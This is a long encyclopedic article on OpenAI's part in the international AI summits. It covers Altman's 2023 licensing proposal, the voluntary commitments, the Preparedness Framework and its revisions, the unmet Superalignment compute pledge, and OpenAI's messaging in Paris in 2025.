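# OpenAI at the Bletchley Park and Paris AI summits

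## The AI summits and what OpenAI asked of governments in 2023

The AI summits are international meetings at which heads of government and ministers discuss artificial intelligence with company executives, researchers and civil society groups. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, attended with its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman had spent much of that year visiting capitals and telling politicians that they should regulate his industry. His requests varied with the audience, which matters when judging the company's later promises.

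### Who convenes the summits

The summits are not based on a treaty, and no permanent body runs them. A government volunteers to host, picks the theme and draws up the guest list. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, where the emphasis moved from safety towards investment and adoption. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", as the Swiss communications office BAKOM announced in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

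The Swiss call Geneva the fifth summit. That count leaves out a special meeting on AI safety in Barbados, which came from the United Nations and was not part of the series hosted by national governments. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was due to co-host the meeting on 23 November 2026.

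The host's control of the guest list shaped Bletchley in particular. British officials planned for around 100 participants, to keep the discussion small, but ended up with about 150. They invited China over domestic objections and gave companies an unusual role. The chief executives of the leading AI developers joined Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, US Vice President Kamala Harris and the president of the European Commission in a private closing session. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also took part. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) wrote that the contacts made there were arguably no less important than the texts.

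### Declarations, chairs' statements and company commitments

The summits produce three kinds of document, and press coverage often runs them together.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the first day of the summit. The governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for dangerous capabilities, but these are political commitments without legal force. No company is a party to the declaration, although the signatories wrote that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Later summit declarations are no more binding. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the Australian government's *The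 Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and ministers issued a separate statement the next day. In New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations signed a declaration that, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted, contained no concrete commitments. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) later put the number of endorsers above 90 and described the principles as voluntary.

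A chair's statement is the host's own account of what participants discussed or agreed. It is not binding, sometimes even on the host. Britain released the roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) "as Chair of the Summit, not as a UK government policy document". The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's statement that most concerns OpenAI, because it names companies alongside governments as supporters of testing new models. Even in that statement, governments only "plan" to act and participants only express a "shared ambition".

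The official statement on testing before release lists ten countries and the EU, but not China. China had signed the declaration, which mentions safety testing only in general terms. Cuéllar, who was present, nevertheless wrote that twenty-eight governments, including China, had joined the companies in committing to tests before release.

Company commitments are the only documents in which firms make promises in their own name. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, in which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, undertook to publish safety frameworks. The text in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, calls them voluntary (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more firms had joined by February 2025. India's government announced another set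 in 2026, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also described as voluntary. These promises are more specific than a declaration, and a reader can check whether a company kept them. But no regulator enforces them, and a company that breaks one risks at most damage to its reputation.

The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that multiple participants suggested voluntary commitments would in time need "a legal or regulatory footing". Altman had asked for something similar six months earlier.

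### The licensing proposal

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Much of his written statement described OpenAI's products and its existing precautions. The company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, its best model, before releasing it. It had brought in outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, and had let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, run a preliminary evaluation of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own.

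In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) made three requests of government. First, he said companies working on the most powerful models should meet safety requirements, including testing the models internally and externally before release and publishing the results. To ensure this, the government should consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Second, a wide range of experts should help write the standards and keep them up to date. Third, policymakers should work out how to apply licensing globally, perhaps with some form of intergovernmental oversight.

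Altman was asking for binding rules, which few chief executives do, but he left open two points that would decide their effect. He suggested either licensing or registration without choosing between them. Licensing would make developers wait for permission, while registration would only require them to tell the government what they were doing. He also did not define the threshold, so nobody could tell from the text whether GPT-4 would have fallen above or below it.

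Altman was more definite in his spoken answers at the hearing than in his written statement. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also proposed safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and audits by experts independent of the company and the agency. The written statement mentions external testing and "external validation mechanisms", which could mean an audit or something much weaker. Accounts of the hearing that say Altman called for licences and audits are accurate about his spoken answers but somewhat overstate the written statement.

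A licensing regime could protect the leading companies from competition, because OpenAI could afford to comply and a start-up might not. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a witness at the same hearing, preferred rules for particular uses of AI, enforced by existing agencies. Altman's answer to the concern about competition was that the threshold would exempt smaller developers. How well that answers the concern depends on where the threshold is set and who helps set it, and under his second request those experts could well include OpenAI's own.

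### London and Brussels

Eight days after the hearing, Altman was in London on a world tour that combined public talks with visits to heads of government. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance...* (Kahn, 2023) describes his talk at University College London, where admirers filled a 985-seat hall and protesters outside called for OpenAI to stop trying to build human-level AI. Altman told the audience that regulators should find a balance between America's tendency to leave new technology alone and Europe's readiness to intervene. He wanted open-source development to thrive, but he also wanted global rules for the very largest systems, which might lead to superintelligence, that were at least as serious as those for nuclear material. He had recently co-written a blog post proposing an international agency for such systems, modeled on the International Atomic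 Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

That evening he met Sunak, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of OpenAI's two closest rivals. The joint statement Downing Street released afterwards covered safety measures, voluntary steps the companies were considering, and possible international collaboration on regulation. It mentioned risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Two weeks later, during a visit to Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. The timing suggests that the developers' warnings influenced him, and he later said they did, but it does not show that any one company chose the subject.

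Altman had a different message for the European Union, which was then drafting its AI Act. The law sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. On the day of the University College talk, Altman told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would cease operating in the EU if it could not. Reuters quoted him as calling the current draft over-regulation. After a sharp reaction in Europe, he wrote on Twitter on 26 May that the company was excited to keep operating there and had "no plans to leave", but he did not withdraw his criticism of the draft.

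In June 2023, Billy Perrigo of *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials on the AI Act in 2022, before the tour. The documents had been obtained from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules. In a September 2022 paper, the company argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, though customers might use it in high-risk ways. It objected to a proposed amendment that could have classed text and image generators as high-risk if their output might pass for human work, and argued that the Act's separate labelling duties would be enough. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and gave their makers lighter duties instead. OpenAI told *Time* that it had commented at policymakers' request and that it supported the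 EU's aims. Other companies had pressed for similar changes, so the outcome cannot be attributed to OpenAI alone.

OpenAI's call for regulation in the Senate and its resistance to EU rules can be read as consistent. On this reading, it wanted strict oversight of future models above some level of capability, and thought that existing ones should face duties according to how people used them. Its views may also have changed, since its EU paper predates both ChatGPT and the Senate hearing. The remark about ceasing operations is harder to reconcile with either explanation, because it came eight days after the testimony. OpenAI welcomed an undrafted law for models that did not yet exist, but resisted detailed obligations on products it was already selling. This does not prove bad faith, but it makes the Senate testimony alone a poor guide to what the company would accept in practice.

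### The White House commitments

Congress did not take up the licensing proposal. Altman had told the senators that he looked forward to announcing "meaningful steps" with the administration, and on 21 July 2023 the White House published eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These were the first concrete result of OpenAI's talks in Washington.

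The companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find flaws before release, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders who found vulnerabilities, develop watermarks or other ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Finally, they committed to research AI's social risks and to use AI on large public problems. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best models already released, such as GPT-4. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

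The July text keeps the testing and published reports from the testimony but drops the means of enforcing them. It includes no licence that a company could lose, no agency, and no independent auditor with the power to find a company in breach. A company could choose its own external testers and set their terms, and still keep its promise. OpenAI was hardly to blame for the lack of a statute, which only Congress could pass. But by the summer it had gone from asking for binding rules to making a promise it was free to break, and the summits adopted the same voluntary approach.

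### Why Britain chose frontier risk

The British government focused its summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI models, which had no forum of their own. The government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public published in the last week of October, narrowed the subject to two risks. These were misuse, for example by someone who uses a model to help plan a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over systems that people had meant to align with their intentions. Officials wrote that they did not want to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but that other bodies already dealt with these, among them the OECD, the Council of Europe and a G7 process begun in Hiroshima.

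In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) added more political reasons. He told the Royal Society on 26 October that the biggest developers were themselves warning of extreme risks, and that leaders had a responsibility to take them seriously. He quoted a public statement from that May, signed by Altman among others, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak called the loss of human control the most unlikely of the dangers and told the public not to lose sleep over it. He relied more on the argument that only the developers were testing their models for safety while competing to build the best ones quickly, and that governments "should not rely on them marking their own homework". He also said that only a government could properly assess a threat to national security.

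More than a hundred civil society groups and individuals objected to the choice in an open letter, which called the summit a missed opportunity that was too close to the big technology companies and too distant from people AI was already affecting. Delegates also disagreed about the summit's scope, and some suggested that wider social harms might pose an urgent threat to democracy and human rights.

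Sunak disagreed with the position on regulation that Altman had taken at the Senate hearing. Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", he said, because nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand. Instead, he would build expertise within government. Britain had already invested £100 million in a taskforce, and a new AI Safety Institute would examine and test new models. He also expected a reputation for safe AI to bring jobs and investment to Britain. He said AI companies had already trusted the UK with "privileged access to their models", but no British law required them to give it, so the institute could test a model before release only if its developer agreed.

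## What OpenAI promised at Bletchley Park, and what became of it

In September 2023, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, also asked AI developers to explain how they handled dangerous models. Six companies had published safety policies by 27 October, the Friday before the summit. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) also introduced a government paper on good practice. The paper's most demanding idea was "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer decides in advance which risks to monitor and what level of dangerous capability would make it slow down or pause. Companies had no obligation to follow the paper.

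### The safety policy of October 2023

OpenAI (2023) answered the request with *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. Much of the document described work the company had already done. Before releasing GPT-4, for example, OpenAI had testers compare it with ordinary search engines as a source of information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that GPT-4 alone would not enable someone to acquire such weapons, but that it could shorten some of the research by several hours. Outside security experts found that the model could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing code to exploit them.

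In the document, OpenAI also promised to write a policy on how it would test for dangerous capabilities and who would oversee the decisions that followed. The policy was at first called the Risk-Informed Development Policy and soon renamed the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI avoided the name "responsible scaling policy", which its rival Anthropic used, because better algorithms could make a model much more capable without making it larger.

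A new Preparedness team would do the testing. OpenAI put Aleksander Madry in charge and gave the team four subjects: persuasion tailored to individuals, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help.

The third promise concerned superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI planned to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The usual training methods rely on people judging a model's output, and the company expected these methods to fail once people could no longer supervise the model reliably. It gave itself four years to solve the problem. This was the only promise with a number in it, but outsiders could not check it the way they could check whether a framework appeared.

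### What outsiders made of it

A group of 15 academics and AI specialists compared the six policies with the 42 practices in the government's paper. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, gave each policy 2 points for a practice it clearly met, 1 for one it possibly met and 0 for one it failed to meet. OpenAI scored 74%, behind Anthropic (82%), Google DeepMind (75%) and Microsoft (75%), and ahead of Amazon (58%) and Meta (48%). OpenAI was about one point out of 84 behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, too small a difference to rank it below them.

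OpenAI lost most of its points on capability scaling because it did not have a policy yet. The reviewers noted that the company had not said whether it would set risk thresholds in advance, add protections at each one, or prepare to pause. They also marked it down slightly on security. They called its safety research excellent, but thought the government might have worded the practice of conducting such research too loosely, since all six companies met it.

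Nate Soares and Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting progress towards smarter-than-human AI, rated OpenAI more favourably relative to other companies but were much harsher about its policy overall. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Soares ranked OpenAI just behind Anthropic, and Gray judged the two about equal. Both put Google DeepMind third, well behind. But Soares thought none of the policies were close to adequate and would have given every company an F. Gray thought OpenAI's four-year plan for superalignment was "wildly unrealistic", though he appreciated that the company had acknowledged the problem and made a prediction that could turn out wrong.

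Gray also pointed out that policies like these didn't contain much to evaluate, and that a proper judgement would need the companies' track records. Soares wanted panels of independent actuaries to assess the risks, so that nobody would have to take a company's word for them. The Cambridge-led scores have the same limitation, since they measure what each company wrote.

### The closed session and the testing statement

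According to the UK government's summary, participants in the summit, including its private session on 2 November, raised ideas that went well beyond voluntary testing. One was to presume certain models dangerous until their developers proved them safe. This would have created "gates" before release, much like the licences Altman had proposed in May. Another was for governments to test models early in their training. The summary does not attribute views to individuals, so readers cannot tell from it whether Altman supported either idea.

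The participants did agree on the safety testing statement, in which the UK government named OpenAI among ten industry participants. They accepted that developers should assess the risks of new models before and after release. The statement made developers responsible for devising and conducting safety tests, and gave governments an increasing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated models developed in their own countries. In OpenAI's case, that role fell to the US government. The new UK AI Safety Institute aimed to be ready to test the models due for release in 2024.

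The host's summary went further than the statement. In it, the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and Britain welcomed their commitments to let the institute test models before release. Neither document defined "appropriate", set a minimum testing period, or required a company to act on the results.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a "landmark agreement" and said the companies would deepen Britain's access to their models. It is doubtful how much of this was new. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, pointed out that Sunak had already announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access". Sunak did not explain how the November agreement differed, or whether testers would receive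 model weights or could only query the models. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* noted that it was unclear which models the agreement covered, or when.

Altman's public statement that day was a written endorsement of the institute, one of many in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. He predicted it would make "important contributions" to the science of measuring frontier risks, linked its work to OpenAI's mission, and said he looked forward to working with it, but he did not mention access to unreleased models.

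No remark by Altman at Bletchley Park appears to be documented. Perrigo, who reported from the summit, listed him among the attendees and quoted other delegates, including Mustafa Suleyman of the AI company Inflection, but did not quote Altman. Reporters had little opportunity to hear him. UKTN (2023) reported in *Four takeaways from Bletchley Park* that journalists were confined to a media centre in a separate building, with a handful of brief interviews and some off-the-record briefings. The UK government's notes on that day's ministerial roundtables also attribute no remarks to him.

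Altman did speak at length in Cambridge that autumn, when he accepted the Hawking Fellowship on OpenAI's behalf. The Cambridge Union's *Michaelmas Term 2023* (2023) placed the ceremony in November, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* reported his remarks without giving the day. He told students that "safety in theory is easy" and that the hard part was making a system both safe and useful to hundreds of millions of people, which required contact with the real world. He disagreed with immediately open-sourcing every model, and again suggested that the world might need a global regulator like those for nuclear power.

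OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, fifteen days after the closed session and a day after the appearance described in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (Mollman, 2023). He was soon back in charge.

### The framework arrives

OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, less than two months after promising it. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) summarizes the rules. The company would score each model from low to critical, before and after adding safety measures, in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could release a model only if the score after those measures was medium or below, and could continue developing one only if that score was high or below.

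This filled most of the gap for which OpenAI had lost points in the Cambridge-led review. OpenAI now had thresholds, consequences for crossing them, and a level at which development had to stop. It had kept its promise to publish a framework, and the framework was more substantial than the October document required.

But OpenAI still did the scoring itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, company leaders made the final decision, and the board oversaw them. In May 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee with the power to delay a release. No outside body had similar power, and OpenAI could change the thresholds whenever it chose.

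### The missing computing power

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team less than a year after forming it. Sutskever and Leike both left the company in May 2024, and the team's roughly 25 members were moved to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to the promised share. Company leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, even though its total use was far below 20%.

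Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Five sources said the trouble worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, in which Sutskever had taken part, while another said the team had faced it from the beginning. In April 2026 Tech Brew reported that a *New Yorker* investigation had found the team received only around 1% to 2%.

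OpenAI had originally said it would spend the 20% over four years, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether that meant equal yearly shares or a large amount at the end. A slow first year was therefore compatible with the promise in principle. That defence failed once OpenAI disbanded the team, unless it intended to give the same computing power to similar research elsewhere in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by promising to strengthen safety work, but they emphasised testing models under development rather than theoretical work on future ones. The pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in June 2023, not of its current computing power. On the available evidence, OpenAI broke the pledge even though it had become easier to meet as the company grew.

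### Seoul and the government tests

Kahn's article appeared on 21 May 2024, the day OpenAI made the Seoul commitments. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that the safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit. The companies also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or release a model if they could not.

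In the Seoul commitments, OpenAI largely promised to do what it had already done. In its *OpenAI safety update* for the summit, OpenAI (2024) described the commitments as in line with steps it had taken and cited the Preparedness Framework as the kind of document they called for. It restated the rule against releasing models that scored above medium after safety measures. It also listed ten safety practices and wrote that its investment in safety would "only increase over time", but did not mention the computing pledge or the team it had just disbanded. The commitments were new in that OpenAI had now promised governments and other companies, as well as its own readers, that it would have a policy like the Preparedness Framework.

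The testing promise took longer. On 29 August 2024, almost ten months after Bletchley, OpenAI announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute on research, testing and evaluation, which also covered work with the British institute. The two institutes then evaluated o1-preview and o1, models that OpenAI had trained to reason through problems before answering. OpenAI's 2025 progress report names no earlier model that either institute had tested. More than 70 outside experts had helped assess the risks of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, but they did so through OpenAI's own testing programme, not the state-led testing that Sunak had announced.

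By the end of 2024, OpenAI had therefore done what the Bletchley participants asked, though somewhat late. It has continued to cooperate, still voluntarily, and the British body, now called the AI Security Institute, published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026.

### A "signatory" of the Bletchley Declaration

Three days before the Paris summit, OpenAI published its progress report and a shorter web post that combined safety with its message about economic growth. Besides the framework and the government tests, the report lists published safety reports on new models, rewards for people who find security flaws, and data attached to AI-generated images to show their origin. In it, OpenAI says it is committed to fulfilling its promises from the earlier summits. The report does not mention the 20% pledge, which was in the policy OpenAI had written for Bletchley.

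In the web post, OpenAI (2025) called itself "a signatory to both the Bletchley Declaration" and the "Seoul Framework". The first claim is wrong, because only governments and the EU agreed to the declaration. The UK government's list of them still included no companies when it was updated six days after OpenAI's post.

OpenAI probably confused the declaration with the safety testing statement, which does name the company. Axios had made a similar mistake in 2023, when it reported that 27 governments had agreed to test models and that OpenAI and others had signed the same agreement. Only ten countries and the EU had joined the companies in the testing statement. The longer progress report avoids the error by referring only to voluntary commitments made at the summits. OpenAI's error flattered the company by presenting it as a party, alongside governments, to an international declaration, when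 its promise at Bletchley was a looser one to cooperate on testing. The claim about Seoul is correct in substance, because OpenAI did make those commitments in its own name.

### Rewriting the rules

OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and published the new version that April. The revision replaced the four risk levels with two capability levels, High and Critical. Before release, a model with High capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the tracked risks and said it would handle it through other policies.

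The change loosens the rules less than it may appear, because the 2023 version also let OpenAI release a dangerous model if safety measures lowered its score to medium. But the 2023 version required that score, and the new one relies more on OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards are sufficient.

A new clause on competitors attracted more criticism. It allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself would decide whether these conditions had been met. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. There is a reasonable case for the clause, since one company's restrictions may protect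 nobody if a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere. But it also lets the least careful company weaken the others' rules, which is the kind of race that common commitments are supposed to prevent.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, gave OpenAI an overall C in its index of company safety practices. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. In June, Fortune (2025) reported on "The OpenAI Files", in which two watchdog groups used legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts to question the company's commitment to safety. Neither review used the 42 practices from 2023, so they do not show whether OpenAI had improved on its 74%. Tech Brew's verdict in 2026, after the *New Yorker* investigation, was "safety on paper only". That fits the computing pledge well, but not the government tests, which took place.

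On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the revised framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework again. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, making Astra its first model at that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

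The 2023 rules would have required OpenAI to stop developing Astra if it still scored critical after safety measures. The 2025 version required stronger safeguards for that rating, and the company went on to prepare the model for release. It is uncertain whether the older rules would have stopped Astra, since it might have scored lower under them once those safeguards were in place. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success. Participants at Bletchley had suggested that governments should test models during training. OpenAI now accepted that safety checks had to begin that early, but its guidelines were for documents that developers would write themselves.

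## OpenAI in Paris, February 2025

The third summit met at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. President Emmanuel Macron's government named it the AI Action Summit. In CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli explained that "action" in practice meant adopting AI, and that Macron wanted to emphasize optimism rather than risk management. The main themes were innovation and investment, culture, the environment, and access to AI for poorer countries. Britain had kept its summit small, but France hosted more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, which made agreement harder but made it easier to attract investors. On the eve of the summit, Macron announced about €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

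Seven months earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had set out the reasoning for such a change, which was that many governments worried most about missing the benefits of AI, so openness and innovation would appeal to them more than talk of future dangers. The Seoul summit had already dropped "safety" from its name. Carnegie also warned that France would have to convince others that it was not simply protecting its own AI companies. France did not convince everyone. The French newsletter Cafétech wrote in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* that a meeting officially about AI in the public interest had mostly resembled a vast promotional campaign for France.

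By February 2025 there was also pressure from abroad. President Donald Trump was undoing his predecessor's AI rules, and in January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful reasoning model for free. According to a Reuters report carried by Zawya, Macron told French regional newspapers that having no rules was dangerous, but that Europe could also give itself too many. He hoped the EU would apply its new AI Act flexibly to help European start-ups. The host had already put growth on the agenda, so OpenAI did not have to push for it.

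### The statement of 7 February

The web post OpenAI published three days before the summit began with how AI could "drive economic growth". The company was bringing an event series called "AI Economics" to Paris, where policymakers would meet experts on the economics of innovation. Similar events would follow in London and Brussels. OpenAI would then publish an Economic Blueprint for Europe, a set of policy recommendations like the one it had released in the United States that year.

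OpenAI's customers included the drug company Sanofi, which was using its technology to speed up clinical trials, and the telecoms company Orange, which planned to adapt an OpenAI speech model to regional African languages. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. OpenAI said it would take part in the summit's business day at Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris, and mentioned two French start-ups that used its models.

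The post turned to safety after the economic part, covered it in about as much detail, and linked to the longer progress report on OpenAI's commitments. The company said it had published system cards, its safety reports on new models, for five models since the Seoul summit. It also hoped to use "insights from the Paris summit" when revising its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI promised governments recommendations on the economy but asked them for nothing on safety. It described its own safety work and did not mention the licensing that Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

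One of the principles in OpenAI's European blueprint was simpler digital regulation. According to ActuIA, OpenAI considered the existing rules fragmented and sometimes counterproductive for innovative companies, and wanted them harmonised across the EU's single market. The company also called for wide adoption of AI and for user trust in the technology.

### Altman's article in *Le Monde*

Altman was in Berlin on the day OpenAI published its post. According to an AFP report in Dawn (2025), he said the company would comply with EU law but wanted to launch its products in Europe as quickly as elsewhere. He argued that it was in Europe's interest not to fall behind. These comments were milder than his 2023 remark that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU.

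He made the argument at greater length the next day in the French newspaper *Le Monde*. The fullest English account is Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of Paris AI Summit... Sam Altman Criticizes European AI Regulations*. Altman described AI as central to an "existential challenge" for the EU's future. He cited the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who had called for radical reform and €750–800 billion of new investment a year. Altman argued that AI could help by raising productivity, for instance by improving medical diagnoses, speeding up research and helping students learn.

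He wrote that France had a strategy other European countries should follow, and praised its spending on talent and research, its computing infrastructure, and its use of nuclear power to run that infrastructure. He doubted whether the EU as a whole would do the same. He argued that European regulators should consider how their decisions would affect future opportunities while other countries moved ahead. Reuters quoted his statement that "we must allow innovators to innovate, builders to build and developers to develop".

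The French example supports only part of this argument. Most of what Altman praised came from public investment and energy policy, and French companies are subject to the same AI Act as German or Italian ones. France's success may show that Europe needs more computing power and cheaper electricity, but it is weak evidence on whether the Act is too strict. The EU was also still phasing the Act in, so there was little experience yet of what it cost companies.

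The word "existential" had also changed meaning. After Altman met Rishi Sunak in May 2023, their joint statement with other AI developers used it for threats from AI itself, whereas in *Le Monde* it described what might happen to Europe's economy without AI. Altman's view of EU regulation had changed less, since he had already called the draft Act over-regulation in 2023.

### Vance's speech

US Vice President JD Vance addressed the leaders at the Grand Palais on the morning of 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He made four main points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would make sure AI helped American workers.

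Vance criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Near the end he added that this did not mean all safety concerns should "go out the window".

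One passage of Vance's speech was awkward for OpenAI. He said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. He added that when a "massive incumbent" asked for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He did not name a company, but his argument was the main objection to the licensing system Altman had suggested in 2023.

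### Altman at Station F

Reuters listed Altman among the executives due to speak at the summit. A photograph accompanying *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks* (Walt, 2025) shows him talking to Macron on 11 February, but the press does not seem to have reported any speech by Altman at the Grand Palais. He made most of his reported remarks that day across the city at the Station F business event, which thousands of entrepreneurs and technology workers attended.

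Business Today's *Paris AI Summit* (2025) gives the longest account of what was probably the same talk. Altman said an OpenAI model could now perform a "low single-digit percentage" of all economic tasks, and that few people had expected this so soon. He was almost certainly referring to Deep Research, a new product that searches the web and writes long reports on its findings. He had made nearly the same claim about it online the week before.

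Every's *Does OpenAI's Deep Research Put Me Out of a Job?* (2025) pointed out that Altman had called the figure a "very approximate vibe" in the earlier post. It calculated that if the share were 5% and each task stood for one job, the claim would imply replacing 8.2 million American workers. Most jobs combine many tasks, and a tool that can do one of them may leave the worker with the rest, so the calculation is too simple. It still shows how large a claim Altman was making without a measurement to support it. OpenAI had also given some customers access to Deep Research before publishing a system card, which its statement of 7 February promised to do before expanding access.

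Altman expected the next improvements to come in reasoning, in agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and in science, where AI might help cure cancer or make fusion energy work. He advised businesses to use AI to cut costs, since 50 cents of computing could do work worth $500 or more, and to build new products around what the latest models could do. He also praised French engineering and said OpenAI planned to expand its Paris office.

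He praised Vance when answering a question about this advice. Fox News (2025) quoted him as saying that the vice president had "said a lot of things that I really liked". He gave the example of the scale of the economic opportunity and Vance's phrase "lightning in a bottle". He compared the moment to the start of the Industrial Revolution or of the internet.

Altman's "a lot of things" could include Vance's attack on regulation and his dismissal of safety worries, but the words quoted do not specifically endorse either. Altman had criticised European rules himself three days earlier, so the two men agreed on some of this. They sounded quite different on jobs. Vance told the summit that AI would never replace human beings and that too many industry leaders missed this point, while Altman told companies at Station F that software agents would let them do "way more with way less".

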